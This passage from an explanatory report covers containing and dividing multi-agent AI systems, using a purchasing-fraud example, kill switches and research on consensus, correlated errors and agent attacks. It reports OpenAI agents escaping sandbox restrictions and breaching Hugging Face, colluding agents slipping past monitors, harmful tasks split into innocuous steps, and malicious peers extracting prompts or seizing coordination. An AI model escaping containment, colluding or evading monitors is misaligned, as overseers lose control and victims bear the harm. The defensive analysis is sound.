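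This kill switch is a good example of a mandatory control because a misbehaving agent can't ignore it. But it doesn't necessarily stop everything the model has started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a job's own program may keep running after it loses access to the model. In the purchasing department, a similar halt wouldn't recall a transfer the bank had already accepted, and a script the agent had already started could finish. The company would also have to block the payment agent's requests at the bank's interface.

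OpenAI has not published how often it uses Control Room or how many of the stops were false alarms. Control Room covers only OpenAI's research infrastructure, although the company says it can also quickly withdraw models from its customer-facing service.

The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order, and the time before that can be much longer. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a gap in its internet restrictions to query an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to the company's account in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours later.

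At its limits, the payment agent could lose €125,000 in two and a half hours if it had no daily budget. In 35 seconds, it could make one payment of €5,000 if the rate limit spaces payments evenly. Speeding up the decision would therefore reduce losses much more than speeding up the switch.

OpenAI has a rule that should speed up the decision. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule dates from August, so the confusion in September suggests that a written rule like this also needs automatic enforcement. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation used by the runs it covers.

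OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the incident, so the replay is weaker evidence about attacks that look different. An alert also helps only if staff stop the run, which they didn't do in the original incident.

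### What stops when the orchestrator stops

Halting the drafter would delay some letters, but halting the orchestrator would leave all five workers without instructions, possibly in the middle of a task. For example, the payment agent might have sent a transfer that the ledger agent hasn't recorded, so the invoice would still look unpaid when work resumed.

Stopping a system that much else depends on can seriously disrupt research. After the September escape, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. After the Hugging Face incident, it wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Research also depends on Control Room itself. If it fails or someone disables it, the servers refuse every request from the jobs it covers until it returns. This default, known as failing closed, prevents an attacker from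 escaping control by crashing the system, but a fault in one service can then stop a great deal of research.

Stopping a training run mostly loses time, so failing closed suits it. Stopping other agents can do harm. Reid and colleagues mention a trial by Telstra, an Australian telecommunications company, in which agents respond to an outage by moving critical network applications to healthy hardware. Halting them halfway through could prolong the outage.

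When halting a hub would cause a lot of disruption, people are reluctant to do it on weak evidence, even though an early halt would help most at that stage. A reduced mode limits the disruption by keeping the safer functions running. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning runs on hold while smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

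If the purchasing department halted its orchestrator, the others could work like this:

| Agent | Reduced mode |
|---|---|
| Mail reader | Stores incoming messages but can't edit the supplier notes |
| Ledger agent | Answers questions from staff but can't change the accounts |
| Drafter | Writes drafts that staff send themselves |
| Payment agent | Makes no payments; staff pay urgent invoices directly |
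| Checker | Compares the staff's payments with signed contracts and earlier bank records |

For this to work, staff need a way to reach the workers that doesn't go through the orchestrator. The reduced mode should also rely on records from before the suspected compromise, because a hijacked orchestrator may already have caused false invoices to be recorded. Starting a replacement orchestrator with the old one's memory could bring the problem back.

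Tomašev and colleagues add that whoever stops an agent must be able to track every task it has delegated, and that there must be a safe procedure for restarting if the alarm turns out to be false. In the department, each payment could carry a unique reference that the bank accepts only once, so that resuming an interrupted task can't send the money twice. A person should authorise the restart, and the company should practise the whole procedure before it needs it.

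The restart can also happen in stages. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unexpected failures during internal use of a model for long-running tasks. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and added monitoring that covers whole sequences of actions. It also gave users more visibility and control, then restored limited access.

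If a daily budget limits the department's losses to €20,000, staff can stop only the payment agent while they investigate, and halt the orchestrator if the evidence gets stronger.

### Limits when agents have different owners

The purchasing department can impose all these limits because it owns every agent. That changes in the other two tiers that Reid and colleagues describe in their report, which the Australian government commissioned:

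| Tier | Who can impose limits | Limits available |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The organisation, on every agent | All of those described above |
| A federation with shared rules | Each organisation on its own agents, and the shared platform on what passes between them | Quotas, cancellation periods, transaction delays and circuit breakers for the whole platform |
| The open internet | Each organisation, on its own agents only | Limits on its own exposure, spending and rate of action |

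Individual limits don't cap the total across a federation. If 50 companies each allow their agents to spend €20,000 a day, a fraudulent supplier could collect €1 million in one day without any company exceeding its budget. Each company would see only its own payments, but the platform could detect the pattern and stop payments to that supplier.

Voluntary restraint is also unstable when agents compete for something scarce. Reid and colleagues cite GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models shared a renewable resource such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the models usually depleted it quickly even though a sustainable strategy was available. An owner that tells its agents to hold back may lose out to owners that don't, so the platform has to enforce the quotas. Reid and colleagues add that the platform should keep its circuit-breaker thresholds secret, because agents could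 otherwise learn to stay just below them.

Once a payment has reached another organisation, the sender can't reverse it alone. A clearance period, during which either side can cancel, gives people time to intervene. It works only if both sides agree to it in advance, and it slows legitimate transactions too.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose stricter controls for large markets of agents. They worry that many agents with limited abilities could together become as capable as a single general intelligence. They would sandbox the market, monitor its gateways to the outside, and divide it into smaller markets. An agent that runs code would have to send requests to an agent with access to data through a monitored, deliberately slow gateway instead of calling it directly.

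The proposed circuit breakers would respond in steps. A sudden rise in transactions might first lead to higher fees or a rate limit for the agents involved. A more serious alarm could pause all non-essential activity until someone had classified and contained the problem. Separate triggers, such as an agent creating other agents unusually fast, would quarantine the agent and impose strict resource quotas on it.

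The paper tests none of these proposals. Reid and colleagues don't test their controls either, and offer them as a selection for organisations to choose from. Control Room is in daily use, but only by one company on its own infrastructure. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that a market of agents is useful only if it can affect the outside world, and that every channel that allows this could also allow harm. They recommend starting with prototypes for narrow, controllable uses.

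On the open internet, nobody can impose a quota or a halt on everyone. A company can still refuse to deal with agents it can't verify, or limit how much it risks on each. But one attacker can pose as multiple agents, which is called a Sybil attack. If the limit is €2,000 per unverified supplier, an attacker with ten false identities could take €20,000. The purchasing department would therefore need a single budget for all unverified suppliers.

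## How can one powerful agent's functions be divided?

A budget limits how much a compromised payment agent can take, but the agent can still take that amount on its own. Sharding divides the power to make payments among several agents, so that none of them can take money alone.

In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that agents with narrow abilities and clear interfaces are easier to verify and repair than one agent that can do everything, and that this is worth some loss of capability. They also warn that an orchestrator with access to all the information and tools would recreate the single powerful agent at a higher level. Their remedies include orchestrators that are only allowed to route work, and several independent orchestrators that check each other.

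### Four ways to divide an agent

| Division | In the purchasing department | What one compromised agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| By function | One agent chooses which invoices to pay, another sends the money and a third verifies each payment | Propose a bad payment, or fail to catch one |
| By scope | Each region has its own payment agent, bank account and key | Lose that region's money |
| By data | One agent reads the amounts owed and another the account numbers, and neither holds the full record | Leak or falsify its own part |
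| By decision | Three of five approvers must agree before a supplier's bank details change | Cast one vote |

The department already divides its work by function, but this didn't stop the fraud because its checker had no independent source of information. The orchestrator also still has two functions, deciding what to pay and carrying every message. If an ordinary program carried the messages instead, a hijacked orchestrator could no longer hide a warning from the checker.

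Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes separating rule-making as well. One branch sets the rules for a task, another carries it out, and a third judges the result before anything irreversible happens. The department's payment limits, which no agent may change alone, are an example of such rules. The full proposal depends on a blockchain from Ruan's own foundation, which has its own token. Ruan illustrates the proposal with a design study, not a working deployment.

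Dividing data mainly protects secrets. Hyland and colleagues give the example of a company assistant that should not combine private data, untrusted web content and unrestricted outside communication, because an attacker who reaches such an agent can read the secrets and send them out. Dividing data does less against fraud, because if only one agent holds the account numbers, the others have no copy to check them against.

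### Splitting a key

Dividing a decision works only if the approvers can't be bypassed. One way to ensure this is threshold secret sharing, which Adi Shamir introduced in 1979. It splits a key into n shares so that any t of them can rebuild the key, but fewer than t reveal nothing about it.

Suppose the key is the number 42 and any two of three agents should be able to rebuild it. A trusted program picks a random slope, say 7, and draws the line y = 42 + 7x. It gives the agents the heights of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 49, 56 and 63. Any two points determine the line, and its height at x = 0 is the key. A single point is no help, because some line connects it to every possible key. For a threshold of t, the program uses a curve with t − 1 random coefficients:

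f(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹ (mod p)

Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a prime p, so that the size of a share reveals nothing about the secret.

The key is vulnerable when the shares are combined, because the agent or program that combines them then holds the whole key. Threshold signatures avoid this by having each approver use its share to produce part of a signature. The parts combine into one signature that the bank accepts, without anyone rebuilding the key.

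This protects the key very well, but the mathematics guarantees only that enough shareholders took part, not that their judgement was sound. If all five approvers look up the supplier's account in the shared notes, the fraudulent transfer will collect five valid partial signatures.

### The risk with three of five approvers

Suppose each of five agents has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. If any one of them can cause the harm, the risk is:

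1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

If an attacker needs at least three of the five, it is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

A common-cause failure is one flaw that disables all the agents at once, such as a weakness in a model they share. If there is also a 2% chance of such a failure, the three-of-five risk becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012, or about 2.1%.

| Arrangement | Independent agents | With a 2% common-cause failure |
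|---|---|---|
| One agent acts alone | 5% | 6.9% |
| Any one of five suffices | 22.6% | 24.2% |
| Three of five needed | 0.12% | 2.1% |
| All five needed | 0.00003% | 2.0% |

The common cause accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk in the last two rows, so raising the threshold from three approvers to five barely reduces the risk. Halving the probability of the common cause would cut it roughly in half.

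The second row also describes division by scope. The company is much more likely to have a compromised agent if it uses five regional payment agents instead of one. But each agent holds a fifth of the money, so the expected loss from independent compromises is still 5 × 5% × 1/5 = 5% of the total. The benefit is that a single compromise can no longer empty every account.

### Agreement when some members are faulty

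In the purchasing department, the bank's interface can count the approvals. With a trusted counter, 2f + 1 approvers are enough to withstand f compromised ones, so a rule requiring three approvals out of five withstands two compromised approvers. The problem is harder when the agents have to agree on a result among themselves.

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a group to reach agreement even if some members behave arbitrarily, for example by lying or staying silent. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues about generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors. In the classical result, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones, so four members can tolerate one and seven can tolerate two.

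In a group of n members, f of which may be faulty, an agent can't wait for every reply because the faulty members may never answer. It has to decide after n − f replies. But the silent members may be honest ones with slow connections, in which case f of the replies it received are false. The n − 2f honest replies outnumber the false ones only if n − 2f > f, so n must be at least 3f + 1. A smaller group can be enough if messages arrive on time and members can sign them.

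The guarantee holds when no more than f members are faulty, the honest ones follow the protocol exactly, every member can tell who sent a message, and messages eventually arrive. It does not ensure that what the members agree on is true. If every honest agent starts with the same false account number, the group will reliably agree on it.

Language models don't follow protocols exactly. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree, within 50 rounds, on a number that one of them had proposed at the start. The agents had no stake in which number was chosen. Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without faulty agents reached valid agreement, and success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Telling the better of the two models tested that some agents might be malicious lowered its success from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though all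 the agents were honest.

When the researchers added malicious agents, success fell further. The groups that failed mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a bad value. The study used only two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and the larger one did far better (67.4% against 15.8%), so current models may do better still. The agents also negotiated in free text, which a company can avoid by having ordinary software run the agreement protocol and using the models only to vote.

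*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported much better results: groups of seven tolerated six faulty members, compared with the classical limit of two. The method gives more weight to agents that seem more confident, and its strongest version reads confidence from a model's internal state. The average agent's accuracy rose from 14% to 100% when every agent could communicate with every other, but only to 29% in a star network with a faulty agent at the centre.

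This doesn't overturn the classical limit, because the "faulty" agents here gave a weaker model's wrong answers. Such an agent can adopt a better answer from another agent, whereas a hijacked agent would keep pushing its own and could claim to be certain. The tests also used only ten selected questions per task. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) likewise treats weak agents as faulty.

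Many of these schemes also reintroduce a central agent. According to *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), existing systems typically have a leader that proposes an answer for the others to accept. A series of faulty leaders can delay a decision, and a majority can approve a poor leader's answer.

### Separately written programs that fail together

The threshold arithmetic and Byzantine fault tolerance both depend on how many members fail at once. Engineers faced this question long before language models, when they proposed running several separately written versions of a program and using the majority result.

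*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing it with each other. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random cases.

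The programs were individually very reliable, and 23 of them succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 that the researchers' formula predicted for independent failures. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. The programmers had made some of the same mistakes in geometry, and programs from the two universities failed on the same cases. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one problem, and that their result meant the technique was less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

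*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. Combining five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs contained the same mistake, computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

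Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. The programs in each language also failed together in exactly 419 cases, so those failures probably come from shared mistakes that voting can't remove.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of programs from twelve models on 224 programming problems. Groups of three or five programs achieved 43–44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, they achieved less than 30%.

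### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Approvers judge proposals, so studies of language models as judges are closer to the purchasing department. They often summarise a panel of n judges by the number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of statistical information:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together.

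*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied this to judges that picked the better of two answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured 21 combinations of models and prompts that checked product data.

| Study | Panel | Average correlation | Effective number of judges |
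|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | Nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Adding judges soon stops helping. At Kohli's average correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited panel would be worth only about 2.6 independent judges (1/0.39). When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

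A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model taking part. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

The three-of-five calculation can include these correlations by using the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of correlated events. Each agent's risk stays at 5%, but the agents tend to fail together. With a correlation of 0.21, the chance that at least three of five fail rises from 0.12% to 2.1%, the same as with the 2% common cause. With a correlation of 0.56, it is 4.3%, only slightly below the 5% risk of trusting one agent. These figures only illustrate the size of the effect, because the correlations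 describe wrong answers to test questions rather than compromised agents.

### What makes agents less alike

Dividing functions among **different models** helps, but models from different companies are less independent than they seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

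Hossain and colleagues likewise found that their strongest models shared errors about as much across companies as within one company, but their errors correlated little with those of small open-weight models (0.07). A panel that mixed the two groups was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. However, the weaker members can make the vote less accurate. On one test, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models alone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) suggests choosing models by how differently they write, measured by compressing their outputs together. Among 38 models, the most different pairs shared about half as much excess failure as the most similar pairs.

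For security, it matters more whether the same attack works on several models. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44–81% of the time on the others. *It's a TRAP!* (2025) found that attacks that worked on GPT-5 carried over to other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that worked on the weaker DeepSeek-R1. An attacker who defeats the strongest approver therefore has a good chance against the rest. But in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), strings of characters that a program had optimised against one Qwen model largely failed outside the Qwen family.

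**Different prompts** add little. Hossain and colleagues found no difference in error correlation between judges prompted in the same style and judges prompted in different styles. In *SynthAVE*, a new prompt helped less than a new model family.

**Different tools and agent software** may help more against attacks. *INFUSE* (2026) took attacks that had succeeded against one agent program and repeated them in another, with the same model and task, and 22.4% succeeded again. Some of this drop may come from variation between runs, and an attacker who knew about the second program could adapt to it.

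**Different data sources** matter most for the purchasing fraud, where even five excellent approvers using different models would have read the same false number. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes asking a similar model to check again from consulting an independent source. It cites Bara's proof that a program receiving only reports can't distinguish independent confirmation from several copies of one original report.

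Such copies easily mislead language models. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026), models investigated cyberattacks with four tools, some of which gave corrupted results. When the models accepted a corrupted result, 95% of their explanations cited the number of tools that agreed. The department should therefore require a second source for bank details, such as the signed contract, before paying for a second model.

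A company can estimate only roughly how much these measures reduce shared failures. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures must be extremely rare, no practical experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. An attacker makes the estimate even harder by searching for inputs on which all the approvers fail. A cautious company would assume a common-cause failure rate of a few percent until it has evidence for a lower one.

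### An agent that acts may not verify

A conventional program used as a check avoids many of the weaknesses that language models share. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), all three models tested leaked their secrets under repeated attack, while a fixed output filter prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks.

ElBendary (2026), in *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening*, builds a whole system around such programs. The design, from August 2026, forbids any agent to both act and verify. Each operation has a contract, which specifies its permitted inputs, the conditions that must hold before and after it, and when to call a person. Each contract has its own verifier. For a payment, the process would run like this:

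1. The payment agent proposes a transfer.
2. The verifier checks the proposal against the contract.
3. The payment agent sends the transfer, and the system records what it did.
4. The verifier compares the record with the plan and the contract, and calls a person if they differ.

A conventional program must do every check that has an exact answer, such as whether the data has the right format. Language models may assess what a text means and raise an alarm, but they can't approve anything.

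ElBendary claims that in this design a compromised orchestrator "cannot self-verify its own actions or suppress verification outcomes". The argument considers three things the orchestrator might try:

- **Verify its own work.** The orchestrator counts as an actor, so the rules bar it from being a verifier.
- **Replace the verifier.** Each verifier accepts only a contract with a particular hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. A substituted contract has a different hash, which triggers an alarm.
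- **Skip the check.** A missing check leaves a gap in the log, which later verifiers can detect.

ElBendary describes these as correctness arguments, not formal proofs, and tested no prototype. ElBendary acknowledges that the argument about skipped checks fails without a log that no agent, including the orchestrator, can alter, and leaves the design of such a log to future work. Airlock's outside ledger, which accepts new entries but never changes existing ones, comes close to meeting this requirement. The ledger must still receive the right entries, so software outside the agents must write them.

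The argument about replacement holds only if every new verifier with the correct contract also applies it correctly. A rogue program could confirm the hash and then approve everything, so the platform has to prevent the orchestrator from installing any verifiers. ElBendary requires every verifier to be traceable to a person or company, which would help to find the culprit afterwards.

Detecting a skipped check may also come too late, after the bank has sent the money. Secret sharing is a stronger solution. If the payment agent and the verifier each hold one share of the payment key, and a signature needs both shares, the orchestrator can't get a transfer through without the verifier. A gap in the log would then reveal only an attempted transfer.

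The verifier can only be as good as its contract and its evidence. ElBendary accepts that incomplete or outdated rules remain a weakness. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the central difficulty with evidence is that verifiers often have the same information as the agent they check. The paper recommends that each verdict state what the verifier checked and where. For a new account number, the contract should name a source that the mail reader can't edit, and the verifier should read that source directly instead of accepting a copy from the orchestrator.

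## When does distributing functions make a system less secure?

Splitting the payment key makes theft harder, but the second key holder and the link between the two holders also need protection. Each additional agent that reads outside text gives attackers another place to plant an instruction, and each additional link gives that instruction another way to spread. If compromising any one agent is enough to cause harm, adding agents raises the risk, as in the example of the five regional payment agents. Researchers have also measured several less obvious drawbacks of dividing functions.

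### Harmful requests split into harmless steps

A model can refuse a harmful request only if it recognises the harm, which is harder when an orchestrator breaks the request into steps and gives each worker only one. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tests this by adapting three single-agent benchmarks to teams of agents. BrowserART has 100 harmful web tasks such as phishing, RedCode-Gen has 160 requests for malware, and OS-Harm supplied 44 harmful desktop tasks. The attacker is the user, and all the agents are honest. The paper compares 13 architectures that differ in the agents' roles, their topology and how much of each other's work they can see.

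These are the shares of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed, alone or in teams with four specialists:

| Architecture | Web tasks | Malware | Desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The star team was the riskiest on web tasks and the safest on desktop and malware tasks. The gaps between star and chain on the web and malware tasks are too large to be explained by chance. The desktop ranking is much weaker evidence, because star and chain differ by only three tasks.

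A likely explanation is that agents differed in how much of the request they could see. In the web mesh, every agent saw the user's goal and could refuse on its own, while the star's specialists received instructions such as to click a button. The malware chain ran from design through coding and review to testing, so later agents saw what looked like an ordinary specification. The chain refused 8% of malware requests at the planning stage, compared with 84% for the single agent. But the experiments did not separate this from other differences between the environments.

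On web tasks, delegation alone did not increase the share of harmful tasks completed. GPT-4o completed 3–5% of them with an orchestrator and one executor, fewer than it did as a single agent, but 38% with two specialists. The specialist teams also did slightly better than the single agent on legitimate web tasks (95–98% against 93%), so a company that tested only performance would have seen an improvement. On malware tasks, every form of delegation raised the completion rate, to between 14% and 26%.

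Letting agents see each other's full history had no consistent effect. It cut the share of malware tasks completed from 20.6% to 15.0% in the mesh and raised it from 17.5% to 23.8% in the star. The other four changes were all under five percentage points.

The choice of model often mattered more than the architecture. On web tasks, GPT-5.4 never exceeded 3% and Claude Sonnet 4 never exceeded 7%, whereas using two specialists raised Qwen3-VL from 9% to 40% and Llama 70B from 27% to 42%. The researchers tested all six models on web tasks, but only three on desktop tasks and two on malware requests. They gave the teams no monitors or other defences and did not test prompt injection or hijacked agents. However, a hijacked orchestrator could split up a harmful task in the same way, as in the invented-invoice attack, where every worker received an ordinary instruction.

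*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, also tested defences. Moving the model Qwen3-235B from a single agent to a star of agents raised its rate of harmful web tasks from 17% to 36%. Adding security instructions to the agents' prompts then cut the rate to 7%.

In a coding test, monitoring worked less well when the harm came from a combination of actions. A language model that checked each action cut the success rate of one compromised agent from 72% to 12%. But two colluding agents succeeded 30% of the time with or without the monitor, because each agent's actions could look harmless on their own. A guardian agent that also kept a history did no better, with the colluding agents succeeding 34% of the time. The monitor ran on GPT-5 Nano, a small model, so a stronger monitor might catch more attacks. The attacks also followed fixed templates,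 and an attacker who adapted might evade detection more often.

### Private facts pieced together from harmless answers

Suppose the department lets its agents answer suppliers' questions. A paper supplier asks how much the company spent on paper last year, and the ledger agent answers €47,000. The supplier then asks the drafter how many boxes the company ordered, and is told 1,000. The supplier knows that it sold 400 of those boxes for €20,000 and that the company has only one other paper supplier. It can therefore work out that its rival sold 600 boxes for €27,000, or €45 each, even though neither agent disclosed that price.

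*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) calls this compositional privacy leakage and compares two defences. In the first, each agent reasons about what the person asking might be trying to infer, which reduced leaks but noticeably hurt the agents' ordinary work. In the second, agents consult one another before answering, which balanced privacy and usefulness better.

Information-flow labels miss this kind of leak if the company has labelled each answer public, because the join of two public labels is public. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) describes leakage by combination as the outcome most specific to agents and least addressed by controls on single steps. A single agent could make the same mistake across two emails, but it could check its own earlier answers. Divided agents would need a shared record of what they have told each supplier, and attackers would have a reason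 to steal that record.

### One malicious agent among peers

Some systems have no orchestrator. Each agent does what it can of a task, then chooses which agent gets the rest. This suits agents with different owners, but nobody sees the whole task.

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four agents in which one, chosen at random, was malicious. The tasks came from HiddenBench, which spreads the necessary facts among the agents so that none can solve a task alone. The malicious agent could see the other agents' advertised abilities, the user's task and the work it had received. It could send any message, delay a task or drop it, but it could not forge messages, read other agents' conversations or collude.

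The researchers ran 20 tasks five times for each attack. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the task reached the malicious agent in 63–74% of runs. In the runs that did reach it, these were the effects:

| Malicious agent's action | Measure | GPT-6.1 Sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a wrong answer | Correct answers lost | 100% | 100% |
| Tells another agent to return one | Correct answers lost | 86% | 91% |
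| Passes on a false intermediate result | Correct answers lost | 46% | 86% |
| Pads the task with useless text | Input tokens | 7.7 times normal | 1.5 times normal |
| Declares itself coordinator | Running time | 2.7 times normal | 3.2 times normal |
| Asks an agent for its relevant past tasks | Text leaked | 94% | 55% |
| Asks an agent for its system prompt | Text leaked | 1% | 33% |

By returning wrong answers, one malicious agent in four spoiled about 71% of the results that GPT-6.1 Sol would otherwise have got right, even counting the runs that never reached that agent. The researchers did not run the same attacks on a team with an orchestrator, so the results don't show that decentralisation made the damage worse.

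The proposed defence is a signed record that travels with the task. Each agent signs its message and includes a hash of the previous one, so an agent that alters, removes or reorders earlier steps leaves evidence. The user also signs a list of permitted agents and a deadline. The signatures added negligible delay.

If every agent checks the whole record, the signatures expose four of the 13 attacks while the task is still running, including a rewritten task and a self-appointed coordinator. They can narrow the blame only to the two agents on either side of the faulty link. For the other nine attacks, a language model reads the record afterwards and identifies a suspect. On average, the malicious agent was among those blamed in 98% of cases. Precision, which falls when innocent agents are also blamed, was 83%.

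These figures measure attribution rather than detection. Laws and colleagues told the auditing model that exactly one agent was malicious, and it had to name one even if none looked suspicious. They do not report a false-accusation rate for honest runs. The attacks were also recorded on the undefended system, so the attackers had not adapted to the auditor. On seven of the attacks, the auditor identified the culprit 96% of the time when its instructions described an attacker's goals, compared with 64% when they only asked it to find the agent that made a mistake.

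Predicting the effects of removing agents, a different kind of attribution, also got harder when a team had more kinds of link. In the PlanCraft tests by Lu and colleagues, the rank correlations between predicted and real effects were 0.67–0.80 for star teams and 0.52–0.72 for peer teams, but close to zero (−0.08 to 0.14) for hybrid teams, which combined the two structures.

### Ordinary mistakes and extra work

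Distributing functions can also spread accidental errors. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested single agents and four kinds of team in 260 configurations, with nine models and six benchmarks. In their "independent" teams, the system joined the workers' outputs without checking them. The error factor below is an estimate, based on the agents' logs, of how much coordination failures multiplied errors.

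| Coordination | Tasks completed | Average turns | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Peers (decentralised) | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator (centralised) | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator and peer links (hybrid) | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

Although independent teams had an error factor of 17.2, they failed 1.18 times as often as single agents (63.0% of tasks versus 53.4%). The error factor also did not significantly predict performance in an analysis that controlled for other features of the teams, such as efficiency.

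Central coordination contained errors because the orchestrator checked the workers' results before combining them. Peers could also catch some errors by challenging one another. Dividing work is therefore riskiest when nobody compares the results. But these errors were accidental, and a hijacked orchestrator could approve whatever results suited the attacker. Peer review also has limits. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of larger models reached near-total consensus and corrected few errors, while smaller models stayed more independent.

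Teams with an orchestrator took 3.8 times as many turns as a single agent, teams of peers 3.6 times and hybrid teams 6.2 times. Whether teams did better than a single agent depended on the task. Teams with an orchestrator did 81% better in financial analysis, where agents could research different questions in parallel. All four kinds of team did 39–70% worse in a planning game whose steps had to happen in order.

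### Hubs that come back under another name

Agents without an orchestrator still have to find one another, exchange messages, share facts and check results. Designers usually provide a common service for each task, and compromising one of these services can do as much harm as compromising an orchestrator.

| Shared service | What an attacker could do with it | How to limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
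| Shared memory | Change the facts that every agent reads | Give each agent write access only to its own entries |
| Message broker | Withhold, alter or misdirect messages | Have senders sign messages and receivers check them |
| Agent registry | Send work to a hostile agent | Let only named people add or change entries |
| Common verifier | Approve anything | Require a second key share from another component |

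The decentralised system that Laws and colleagues studied has several such services. Agents learn about each other's abilities from a registry, and the signed record depends on a public store of keys and a trusted auditor. An agent can also make itself a hub with one message. In the self-appointed coordinator attack, a malicious agent edits the task to say that all work must pass through it, and honest agents comply.

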